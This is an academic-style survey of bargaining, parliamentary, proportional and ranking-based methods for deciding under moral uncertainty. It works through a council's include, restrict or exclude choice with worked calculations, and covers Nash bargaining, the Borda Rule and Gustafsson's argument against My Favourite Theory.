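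## The moral parliament and bargaining between theories, 2009 to 2025

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and she does whatever they decide. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the idea a metaphor and admitted that it left much open.

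His example is a person with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates would give up influence on most issues to get their way on the few they consider extremely important. The person might then donate part of her income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live selfishly.

A plain majority vote would discourage such bargains, because 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore supposed that the delegates falsely believe the parliament chooses by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief makes even a small group's votes worth bargaining for. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, so the person doesn't risk drawing an option that hardly any delegate wanted.

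Newberry and Ord (2021) worked this out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, and want the linguine. Ten count all animals and want the curry, and twenty object only to pork. Newberry and Ord think this parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

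That seems a reasonable guess, but in other cases the procedure leaves the result open. Suppose the council's credence in T2 is 0.3, so that 70 delegates represent T1 and 30 represent T2. Without a deal, they expect a 70% chance of Include and a 30% chance of Exclude, which is worth 7 on T1 and 3 on T2. Now suppose they make a deal in which all of T2's delegates and some of T1's vote for Restrict. If 10 of T1's delegates do so, the lottery they expect is worth 8 on T1 and 3.2 on T2. If 25 do so, it is worth 7.25 and 4.4. Either deal is better for both sides than no deal, but Include wins the actual vote by 60 to 40 under the first and loses it by 45 to 55 under the second. We need a theory of bargaining to predict which deal the delegates would make.

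Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would not select. Suppose Restrict were worth only 4 on each theory. Either Include or Exclude would then have a higher expected choiceworthiness, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. But delegates who expected a proportional lottery would have no reason to agree on Restrict. The lottery's values on the two theories always add up to 10, and Restrict's would add up to 8, so at least one side would lose by accepting it. So with two theories, the voting rule that Newberry and Ord prefer doesn't lead to the poor compromises that they argue some parliaments could choose.

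### Nash's formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and applied a formula that economists use for bargaining between people, based on work by the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, the council should choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^(p₁) × (u₂ − d₂)^(p₂)

where u₁ is the option's value on theory 1, p₁ is the credence in theory 1, and d₁ is the value on theory 1 of the disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if bargaining fails. The terms for theory 2 work the same way, and each further theory adds another factor. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory.

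Nash's original formula leaves out the credences. As Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant explain in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), he proved that it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling a bargainer's values makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the others.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
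- Removing an option that they would not have chosen makes no difference.

The method seems promising for incomparable theories because of the condition about rescaling. If we multiply all of T1's values by 1,000, the difference u₁ − d₁ becomes 1,000 times as large for every option. Every option's product then grows by the same factor, 1,000^(p₁), so their order stays the same. For example, suppose both theories have a p of 0.5 and a disagreement value of 0. Restrict scores √(5 × 8), or 6.3, and an even mixture of Include and Restrict scores √(7.5 × 4), or 5.5. After the rescaling they score 200 and 173, so Restrict is still ahead. Adding a constant to T1's values has no effect, because it changes u₁ and d₁ by the same amount.

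The formula also gives the same result if we divide a theory into two identical versions and split its credence between them, because x^a × x^b equals x^(a+b). Under My Favourite Theory the result can change, since dividing the leading theory can leave another theory with the highest credence.

However, insensitivity to scale is a drawback when theories do share a scale. If the council knew that a wrongful exclusion was 20 times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, it could not use this ratio in Nash's formula. It would reach the same decision if the ratio were 1/20, as long as the credences and the disagreement point were unchanged.

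### A share instead of a threshold

To apply the formula, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow mixtures of options. For the council, a mixture could be a lottery, or a partial share if each theory values shares in proportion to their size. Let the disagreement point give each theory the value of its worst option, which is 0 on both T1 and T2.

If Include and Exclude are the only options, a mixture that gives the community a fraction x of a full share is worth 10x on T1 and 10(1 − x) on T2. The product is largest when x equals 1 − p, where p is the credence in T2. The community gets 70% of a share when that credence is 0.3 and 10% when it is 0.9. It keeps some share at every credence below 1, so there is no exclusion threshold.

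With Restrict added, the solution for p below 0.5 mixes Include and Restrict, with Restrict making up a fraction 2p. From 0.5 to 0.8, the solution is Restrict alone. Above 0.8, it mixes Restrict and Exclude, with Exclude making up a fraction 5p − 4. Full exclusion again requires certainty that T2 is true.

For each of these outcomes, we can calculate the exchange rate, k, at which a council that maximises expected choiceworthiness would be willing to accept it. This rate equals the outcome's gain over the disagreement point on T2 divided by its gain on T1. At p = 0.2, for example, the mixture is worth 8 on T1 and 3.2 on T2, so k is 0.4. At that rate, Include, Restrict and any mixture of them have the same expected choiceworthiness.

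| Credence p in T2 | Bargaining outcome | Implied exchange rate k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% Include, 40% Restrict | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Restrict | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | Restrict | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 50% Restrict, 50% Exclude | 3.6 |

When the outcome is Restrict alone, a range of rates would support it, such as any rate from 0.4 to 1.6 at p = 0.5. But the mixtures at p = 0.2 and p = 0.9 each require one particular rate, and these two rates differ by a factor of nine, so the council's decisions do not reflect a fixed cost ratio.

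The implied rate rises with p because maximising the product also maximises the expected logarithm of the gains. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 5 to 10. As T1 loses credence, its gain shrinks, and each remaining unit of that gain matters more. With only Include and Exclude, this effect exactly cancels the change in credence, so the implied cost ratio is always p/(1 − p), the ratio at which the council would be indifferent between the two options.

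This strong pull towards compromise depends on the council being able to mix options. If it had to choose just one of the three, Restrict would win at every credence strictly between 0 and 1. Include would give T2 a gain of 0 and Exclude would give T1 a gain of 0, so each would have a product of 0.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the formula favours compromise in the wrong way. They describe James, who is unsure whether to give his charity budget to fighting poverty or to animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. If the benefits are proportional to the amounts given, the formula recommends splitting the budget according to his credences, but it also recommends tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin, and suspect either that the benefits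 are not proportional to the amounts or that splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause.

At p = 0.9, with Include and Exclude as the only options, the formula scores giving the religious community a tenth of a share and giving it a one in ten chance of a full share equally. The difference would matter a great deal to the community, because the lottery has a nine in ten chance of excluding it completely.

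### What happens if bargaining fails

These results also depend on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. In a real negotiation, this is usually a matter of fact. Esteban's *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict* starts from the idea that what people agree to depends on how a direct conflict between them would turn out. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that nothing in particular would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so they consider several disagreement points and look for one that makes the bargaining theory give plausible answers.

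One candidate is the outcome of doing nothing. If the community has no share at present, doing nothing amounts to Exclude, which is the best option on T2. Every other option is worse on T2, so T2's representative can refuse any change, however small the credence in T2. If the community already has its share, doing nothing amounts to Include, and T1's representative can refuse any change. The council's decision would then depend entirely on who happened to hold resources when it first met.

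Another candidate is the random dictator, a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with probability equal to the credence in that theory. At p = 0.5, this lottery is worth 5 on each theory. The bargaining solution is then 81% Restrict and 19% Include, rather than Restrict alone as under the earlier assumption. This mixture is worth about 5.9 on T1 and 6.5 on T2.

| Disagreement point | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
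|---|---|---|---|
| Worst value on each theory | 60% Include, 40% Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Random dictator | 72% Include, 28% Restrict | 19% Include, 81% Restrict | 52% Restrict, 48% Exclude |
| Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Include | Include | Include | Include |

A suitable disagreement point can restore an exclusion threshold. Suppose again that Include and Exclude are the only options, and that the council's members expect violence against the community if they fail to agree. The violence would be worth −90 on T1 and 0 on T2, so T1's representative has far more to lose from disagreement. The formula then recommends full exclusion once the credence in T2 reaches 0.1, the same threshold as a cost ratio of 1/9 would give. If the violence were worth −990 on T1, the threshold would be 0.01. If it were instead worth 0 on T1 and −90 on T2, the community would get its full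 share at any credence in T2 up to 0.9.

This makes bargaining less resistant to fanaticism than it first appears. Raising T2's stakes doesn't give it more influence, because rescaling has no effect. But a theory with a tiny credence can still determine the outcome if, according to the other theory, disagreement would be much worse than any available option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition and say it is unclear whether the real cases that worry people meet it, since that depends on the disagreement point.

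The set of options can also affect the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst value among all the options, adding the proposal to punish the community's adherents lowers T1's disagreement value from 0 to −90. With Restrict available, full exclusion then becomes the solution at p = 0.22, whereas it previously required certainty. Variance voting and Lockhart's rule gave a threshold of 0.20 after the same change.

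As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only from options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative is better on one theory and at least as good on the other. Exclude is as good as punishment on T2 and better on T1, so punishment is not on the frontier and has no effect. They point out that someone who prefers expected choiceworthiness can use the same remedy, by equalising the theories' variance only over options on the frontier. But in either case, a small change in an option's value can undo the remedy. If punishment were worth 10.01 on T2, it would be on the frontier, T1's disagreement value would return to −90, and full exclusion would again be the solution at p = 0.22.

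Changing the solution concept affects the result less here than changing the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention several alternatives to Nash's solution, including one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. With equal credences and disagreement values of 0, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution produces 77% Restrict and 23% Include, whereas Nash's solution produces Restrict alone.

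### One bargain or many

The main attraction of Bostrom's parliament was that delegates could trade across issues, but they can do this only if they consider several issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to donate a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. According to utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better and reducing extinction risk is much better. According to the common-sense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better and killing is much worse.

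If Jenny treats the decisions separately, with worst values as the disagreement point, then under the formula she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, so that each theory prevails where it has more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how decisions are grouped the problem of small worlds. They think any choice of a smaller set is arbitrary, and nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once.

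The difference is just as large for the council. In the earlier example, one community asks for a full share and the other for a thousandth of a share. Excluding them loses 10 and 0.01 respectively on T1, while including either one loses 10 on T2. With equal credences and only Include and Exclude available, bargaining over each community separately gives each half of what it asks for, which is worth a total of 5.005 on T1 and 10 on T2. Bargaining over both at once includes the first community in full and excludes the second. This is worth 10 on each theory, which is much better on T1 and no worse on T2.

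Lockhart's rule ignored the difference in stakes between these cases. Bargaining can take it into account without comparing T1 with T2, because the council only needs to know that, on T1, the first case matters far more than the second. But this works only when both cases are part of the same bargain. If the council decides about the large community today and doesn't know about the small one, it again gives the large one half a share.

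Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with their parliament. If it meets separately for each decision, it can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. A single meeting covering a whole lifetime would avoid this, but nobody could work out its outcome. They recommend convening the parliament for the kinds of decision where it intuitively seems appropriate, such as those with significant moral stakes and fairly well-defined options.

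Ecoffet and Lehman tried to build trading across decisions into their simulated agents. In Nash voting, the vote-budget method they compared with variance voting, each theory's program can save votes for the decisions that matter most according to its theory. The researchers often found it difficult to reach a stable equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing its strategy, and in some cases it may be impossible. They also raised the possibility, which they did not investigate, that a program might learn to create high-stakes situations for its rivals so that the rivals use up their votes. The corresponding tactic on a council would be to threaten a community that T1's supporters care about to win concessions elsewhere.

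Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose the size of the bargain. A theory of what to do under moral uncertainty applies when someone is deciding, so her options should be the plans she can decide on at that time. Jenny can decide on both matters together, so she should let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk.

This gives the right answer for Jenny, but it is less helpful for dividing up the long-term future. The council could adopt one plan for the two communities, but not for groups that will only form in three hundred years. A second council with the same members, credences and theories but the ability to plan further ahead might include a community that the first one largely excluded.

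In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of small worlds and the indifference between compromises and coin tosses. In the published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which approach is better. They compare bargaining with a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that rescales theories by a structural feature such as variance. This is a natural comparison because both methods are meant to account for differences in stakes without a prior exchange rate.

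### Proportional shares

Kaczmarek and colleagues begin with philanthropists who already divide money between causes according to how plausible they find the worldviews behind them. Their example is Open Philanthropy, the organisation Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna chose to distribute billions of dollars. They call the principle Proportionality: someone with a credence of 60% in a moral theory should use 60% of her resources as that theory recommends. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had explored a similar approach, in which agents representing the theories receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a Happier Lives Institute working paper by Harry Lloyd, had also explored a similar approach.

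If T1 recommends that the council spend everything on the community and T2 recommends that it spend nothing on it, Proportionality gives the community a share of 1 − p. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula gave the same result when there were two options and the disagreement point was each theory's worst value. In contrast, maximising expected choiceworthiness usually puts everything into one cause. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a dollar spent on deworming pills for children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens according to one theory, and the reverse is true according to another. If we treat these figures as comparable, someone with 60% credence in the first theory should spend all her money on deworming.

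Simple proportional division can go badly wrong, however. In a case called Mining Safari, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Using half the bricks on each shaft kills every animal. The person deciding is evenly divided between Peter Singer's view, which gives the two kinds of animal equal status, and Shelly Kagan's, which gives canaries a lower status. For illustration, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that saving a canary is a quarter as good as saving a giraffe on Kagan's view. Six giraffes and twelve canaries are then worth 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8, which does not fit their head count but leads to the same choice.)

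| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence leads to the worst outcome on both views, because a proportional split doesn't account for how the separate uses of the resources combine.

Procreation, another of their cases, shows that two sides may need a binding agreement even if each takes the other's plans into account. Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. The utilitarian half of her money would pay for fertility treatment and the anti-natalist half for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Bed nets against malaria would be better according to both theories. But whatever the other side does, each side does better by its own standards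 if it spends its half on its favourite cause, so without a binding agreement neither will buy the nets.

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the theories' representatives make contracts, as people do in a market. Each representative starts with a share of the resources proportional to the credence in its theory. The disagreement point is the outcome in which every representative spends its share as its theory recommends, and Nash's formula selects the contract. This version of the formula doesn't use credences as exponents, so a theory's credence affects the result only through its representative's starting share.

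In Procreation, devoting all the money to fertility treatment is worth 10 to the utilitarian and −10 to the anti-natalist. Devoting it all to contraception reverses these values, and devoting it all to bed nets is worth 3 to both. The disagreement point is worth 0 to each side. Spending everything on nets gives the highest available product, 3 × 3 = 9, so Jane should do that.

When a choice has no resources to divide, each representative has a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. In Mining Safari, the lottery without a contract is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9 respectively, so both representatives agree to it.

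Where no contract is possible, the lottery may select an act that a person thinks is probably wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone who could push a man called George in front of a trolley to save two strangers. Her credence is 10% that she should push him and 90% that doing so would violate his rights. On their first proposal, there would be a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. On their second proposal, she does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, so she leaves George alone.

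The second proposal gives the council definite thresholds. Suppose it must choose one of its three options outright. Using Nash's formula without exponents, the representatives agree on a mixture in which Include is the most likely result when p is below 0.31, Restrict when p is between 0.31 and 0.86, and Exclude when p is above 0.86. A council that maximises expected choiceworthiness would switch from Include to Restrict at 0.31 if its exchange rate were 0.71, and to Exclude at 0.86 if the rate were 2.4. So even this version, which has an exclusion threshold, does not correspond to a single cost ratio. If Restrict is unavailable, no contract is possible and the threshold is 0.5.

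### When one theory's share pays for another's atrocity

In the market model, a representative can spend its share as it likes. This is harmless for deworming and soup kitchens, because neither interferes with the other. But in the priests case, T1's representative would spend its share on something that T2 condemns.

Suppose the council's credence in T1 is only 0.1, so that T1's representative owns a tenth of the resources. On T1, giving all the resources to the priests would be worth 10, so giving them a tenth is worth 1. On T2, any outcome in which the priests control the schooling of children is worth 0, even if T2's representative spends the other nine tenths well. T2's representative could offer to pay for something else instead, such as supporting religious communities that let their children go to outside schools. Let this be half as good on T1 as supporting the priests, and a harmless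 waste of money on T2. If a fraction w of the resources goes to these communities and the priests get nothing, the outcome is worth 5w on T1 and 10(1 − w) on T2. (All these figures are invented.)

If there is no agreement, the outcome is worth 1 on T1 and 0 on T2. T1's representative will therefore give up on the priests only if the other communities receive at least a fifth of the resources. The Nash solution gives them 60%, the share w that maximises (5w − 1) × 10(1 − w). A theory with a credence of 0.1 thus determines how the council spends most of its resources, because its original plan was so bad according to the other theory.

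The worse the plan is on T2, the more T1's representative gets. If an outcome in which the priests have a share is worth −8 on T2, all the resources go to T1's second choice under the solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put the credences back as exponents, which makes this less extreme but does not prevent it. T1's second choice then gets 28% of the resources if the outcome with the priests is worth 0 on T2, and all of them if that outcome is worth −72 or less.

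This can happen without anyone making a threat. T1's representative sincerely wants to support the priests, and T2's representative is willing to give up a lot to stop it. In a bargain between real people, though, each group would also have a reason to adopt plans that others find horrifying, or to pretend to have them, so that the others would make concessions to stop them.

Someone could reply that ownership in real markets has limits. Owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to stab people with it, and victims don't have to pay their attackers to refrain. The council could likewise set the disagreement point so that no representative may use its share for an atrocity. T2's representative then wouldn't have to make concessions to prevent one.

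But the council would have to decide what counts as an atrocity, and T1 and T2 disagree about this. If every theory could veto the uses it condemns, T1's representative might veto any plan that leaves the priests without a share, and T2's might veto any plan that gives them one, which would leave no disagreement point. The council could instead prohibit a use when its combined credence in the theories that condemn it exceeds some level, such as 0.9. That level would itself be an exclusion threshold, and to choose it the council would have to judge how bad it is to prohibit an acceptable use compared with permitting an unacceptable one.

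## Deciding without comparisons, and what it costs, 2014 to 2026

Some rules use only the council's credences and each theory's ranking of the options, so the council doesn't have to judge how bad one error is relative to the other.

My Favourite Theory is the simplest of these rules, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version of it in 2014. One refinement deals with ties. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. A rule that lets him follow either view would permit him to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version prevents this by forbidding him to follow whichever of the two theories he violated last.

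A harder problem is how to count theories. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Tracy has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give the worse off. All 98 versions recommend the same option. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so she must do what she is 98% sure is wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman would treat two versions as one theory only if Tracy were certain that she would never face a choice where the two would recommend different options.

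Gustafsson replies that this objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule has its own problems. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a principled way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The reply is fair, but the council would need to know the grouping before it could apply My Favourite Theory. Suppose it has a credence of 0.3 in T1 and 0.7 in T2, but T2 comes in three versions that require different amounts of outside schooling. If the versions count as separate theories and none has a credence above 0.25, the council's favourite theory is T1 and it must include the community.

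My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be right, however we count the theories. But it can never choose a compromise that every theory ranks below another option. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She is evenly divided over whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, and each of the other options is extremely wrong on one of them. Splitting seems sensible, but My Favourite Option excludes it because Susan is certain that it is not the right option.

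### The Borda Rule

MacAskill proposed a less restrictive rule in 2016, based on a voting method devised by Jean-Charles de Borda. It suits theories that rank options without measuring how far apart they are. For example, a theory might rank murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than telling the truth, while the question of which gap is larger has no meaning on that theory. As he explains in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, an option gains a point on each theory for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. We multiply each score by our credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

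In the running example, Include scores 2 on T1 because it beats both other options, Restrict scores 0, and Exclude scores −2. T2 reverses these scores. The totals are 2 − 4p for Include, 0 for Restrict and 4p − 2 for Exclude, where p is the credence in T2. Include wins when p is below 0.5 and Exclude wins when it is above. Restrict never wins outright, and it ties with the other two only when p is exactly 0.5. The rule uses only the order of the options, so Restrict's value of 8 out of 10 on T2 doesn't affect the result.

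Adding an option that nobody wants can still change the result. If we add the option of punishing the community's adherents, which is as good as Exclude on T2 and worse on T1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.44. Ten different punishments would lower it to 0.22. MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a size, as in variance voting. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (2019), Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to assign these sizes without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He prefers the McKelvey uncovered set, a rule that eliminates options that lose to another in a strong sense when we compare them two at a time. With only two theories, the one with more credence wins every such comparison, so this rule also puts the exclusion threshold at 0.5.

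### Why a bare majority might be enough

If the council can only include or exclude the community and gives credence only to T1 and T2, all these rules follow the more credible theory. The exclusion threshold is therefore 0.5, even if a wrongful exclusion would be a catastrophe on T1 and a wrongful inclusion would be a minor mistake on T2.

MacAskill and colleagues find this reckless. Suppose someone has 49% credence in a theory on which an act is gravely wrong, and 51% in a theory on which not doing it is slightly wrong. They think she should accept a slightly higher chance of acting wrongly to avoid the risk of a grave wrong.

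Gustafsson gives a numerical version of this objection and a reply open to defenders of My Favourite Theory. One option is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and the other is worth 4 on both. T1 is slightly more credible, so My Favourite Theory chooses the first option. The objection is that this choice gains only one unit on T1 while risking three on T2. A defender can reply that three units on T2 are more than one unit on T1 only if there is a non-arbitrary exchange rate between them. Without one, there is no fact that more is at stake on T2, so nobody can fault the rule for ignoring it. Calling an option "gravely" wrong on one theory and "slightly" wrong on the other doesn't help either, if each theory grades wrongs only by its own standard.

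This is a good defence of the 0.5 threshold in any single decision. A council that thinks T1 and T2 are incomparable believes there is no fact about how much worse one of its two errors is than the other, so it has not overlooked one.

### A plan that is worse on both theories

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson argued against the rule he had defended. His argument concerns decisions a person expects to make after learning something new about ethics. He calls the options "up" and "down", but we can describe his case as two possible hearings before the council.

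The council starts with a credence of 1/2 in each theory. It knows that a philosopher has just published a compelling new argument for one of them, but it doesn't know which, and thinks each equally likely. The argument will raise the council's credence in the favoured theory to 1/2 + ε, where ε is greater than 0 and less than 1/4. If the argument favours T1, the council will hold a hearing on whether to include a community fully or restrict its share. If it favours T2, the hearing will be on whether to exclude a community or restrict its share. For this case only, the values are Gustafsson's:

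| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Include | 5 | 1 |
| Restrict | 4 | 4 |
| Exclude | 1 | 5 |

My Favourite Theory requires the council to include in the first hearing and exclude in the second. Each time, the choice is 1 better than Restrict according to the favoured theory and 3 worse according to the other.

To find what this plan is worth if T1 is true, we need the probability that the new argument favours T1, given that T1 is true. The probability that the argument favours T1 and T1 is true is 1/2 × (1/2 + ε). Dividing by the probability that T1 is true, which is 1/2, gives 1/2 + ε. The plan's expected value on T1 is therefore

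(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε.

By symmetry, the expected value on T2 is also 3 + 4ε. Choosing Restrict in whichever hearing takes place is worth 4 on either theory, which is more whenever ε is less than 1/4. If ε is 0.1, for example, following My Favourite Theory yields only 3.4 on each theory instead of 4.

Every step of the calculation compares values within a single theory, so someone who thinks comparisons between theories are meaningless has no reason to reject it. Gustafsson's premise is that people should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory they have any credence in.

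We can also ask which exchange rates (units of T2 per unit of T1) would justify each of the council's four possible plans when ε is 0.1.

| If the argument favours T1 | If the argument favours T2 | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 | Rates k at which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | Exclude | 3.4 | 3.4 | None |
| Include | Restrict | 4.6 | 2.8 | Above 2 |
| Restrict | Restrict | 4 | 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
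| Restrict | Exclude | 2.8 | 4.6 | Below 0.5 |

Including the community in the first hearing makes sense only if k is at least 2, and excluding it in the second only if k is at most 0.5. By following whichever theory is ahead, the council acts as though a wrongful exclusion were very serious in the first hearing and minor in the second.

Gustafsson gives another version in which a random event, unrelated to the new argument, decides which hearing takes place, because it may seem contrived for the council's options to depend on which theory the argument supports. The favoured option is now worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and Restrict is worth 6 on both. Suppose T1 is true. If the argument favours T1, My Favourite Theory includes in one hearing and restricts in the other, for an average of 6.5. If the argument favours T2, it restricts in one and excludes in the other, for an average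 of 3.5. Its expected value is 5 + 3ε on each theory. Always choosing Restrict is worth 6, so My Favourite Theory does worse if ε is less than 1/3.

### Which other rules the argument reaches

In a hearing with two options, My Favourite Option and the Borda Rule also pick the option that the more credible theory ranks higher. So do range and variance normalisation if they use only the available options, since each theory then has the same difference in value between the two. All four methods lead to the plan worth 3.4.

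The two normalisations would do better if Include, Restrict and Exclude were on the agenda at both hearings. The theories' ranges and variances would then be equal at k = 1, so both methods would choose Restrict each time. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda Rule would still include in one hearing and exclude in the other. But the council can't count on always having a third option, so this isn't an adequate defence of normalisation.

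Gustafsson thinks the problem affects every approach that avoids comparisons. Without them, we can say only that the theories disagree about a hearing with two options and that one theory is slightly more credible. He finds it hard to see how a conscientious person could not follow the more credible theory. If she follows it in every such choice, she ends up with the worse plan.

This argument has a gap, because a rule could require neither option. For example, Sen's method with no limits on the exchange rate would permit either option in both hearings. A council using it could choose Restrict each time, so the method doesn't require the worse plan. But it doesn't forbid that plan either, and the council would need a further principle to rule it out.

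MacAskill and colleagues had responded in 2020 to an earlier, unpublished argument by Gustafsson about sequences of choices. They said that whether someone ends up with such a sequence depends on whether she should look ahead and choose the best one, which they regard as a separate question from how to handle moral uncertainty. Looking ahead would help the council if it could bind itself before the new argument appeared, because both theories favour a binding rule to choose Restrict, which is worth 4 instead of 3.4. If the council can't bind itself, looking ahead makes no difference, because My Favourite Theory still requires the same choices once the hearing begins.

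### Planning in advance and comparing more options

Gustafsson considers resolute choice, in which the council chooses a plan at the outset and keeps to it. Neither theory would then permit the plan worth 3.4. The best plan according to T1 is to include if the argument favours T1 and otherwise restrict, while the best plan according to T2 is to exclude if the argument favours T2 and otherwise restrict.

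He objects that the council would have to ignore moral evidence. For example, if it adopted T1's plan and the new argument then favoured T2, it would have to choose Restrict even though T2, now its favourite theory, recommended Exclude. He also sees no reason why one moment should have authority over all later ones. This objection is less persuasive for a council than for an individual, since institutions often have founding charters that bind their later decisions. But a charter would only make the council keep to its plan. It would not show that the plan was still right after the evidence changed.

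Another response is to compare more options than those available at a hearing. If the Borda Rule counts every possible option, most options have infinitely many others both above and below them, so their scores are infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Range and variance normalisation have similar trouble with unbounded theories. Gustafsson does not think a prior probability measure over options solves the problem.

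The council could instead compare only the four plans available at the outset. The Borda Rule and range normalisation would then both select Restrict at either hearing. Gustafsson objects that what the council should do at one hearing would then depend on the options at another hearing that can no longer take place. He thinks a choice should not depend on options that can no longer be reached, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

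That principle is plausible for a person who cares only about consequences, and Gustafsson stipulates that T1 and T2 are both consequentialist. It is less obviously plausible for a council, since fairness might require the council to treat one community as it would have treated another in the same position. However, only some moral theories recognise that kind of fairness, so it should affect the values in the table instead of the rule for combining them.

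### Changing the probabilities

Gustafsson also answers an objection to his use of conditional probability. Before the new argument appears, the council gives each hearing a probability of 1/2, so using 0.6 and 0.4 when ε is 0.1 may seem strange. The alternative, imaging, transfers the credence in each possibility where T1 is false to the most similar possibility where T1 is true. Here it leaves the probability of each hearing at 1/2.

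With imaging, My Favourite Theory looks even worse, because its plan is worth 3 on each theory instead of 3.4. Imaging matters in the debate because it challenges the principle behind the argument. Gustafsson rejects imaging because it would also count against maximising expected choiceworthiness when everyone agrees on the exchange rate.

In his example, the new argument raises credence in the favoured theory to 3/4. One option is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and the alternative is worth 2 and 6. If the units are equal, the first option has an expected value of 4 and the second has 3. The conditional method gives the same figures for the two plans on each theory, but imaging reverses them, so it ranks the better choice as worse on both theories. This happens because imaging ignores the fact that good arguments for T1 are more likely to turn up if T1 is true.

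### Bargaining over the whole plan

Gustafsson does not discuss bargaining, but his numbers let us test whether it escapes the problem. Suppose that ε is 0.1, that the council can mix options by lottery, and that it uses Nash's formula with credences as exponents and each theory's worst value as the disagreement point. If it bargains only once a hearing has begun, the favoured theory's option gets a 60% chance and Restrict gets 40%. On T1, this is worth 4.6 if the argument favours T1 and 2.2 if it favours T2, for an expected value of

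0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.64.

The result is the same on T2. This is better than My Favourite Theory's 3.4, but still worse on both theories than choosing Restrict.

If the theories have equal credence and their representatives bargain over whole plans at the outset, the solution is Restrict in either hearing. Nash's formula never selects a plan when another is better on one theory and no worse on the rest, so the argument does not apply to this kind of bargaining.

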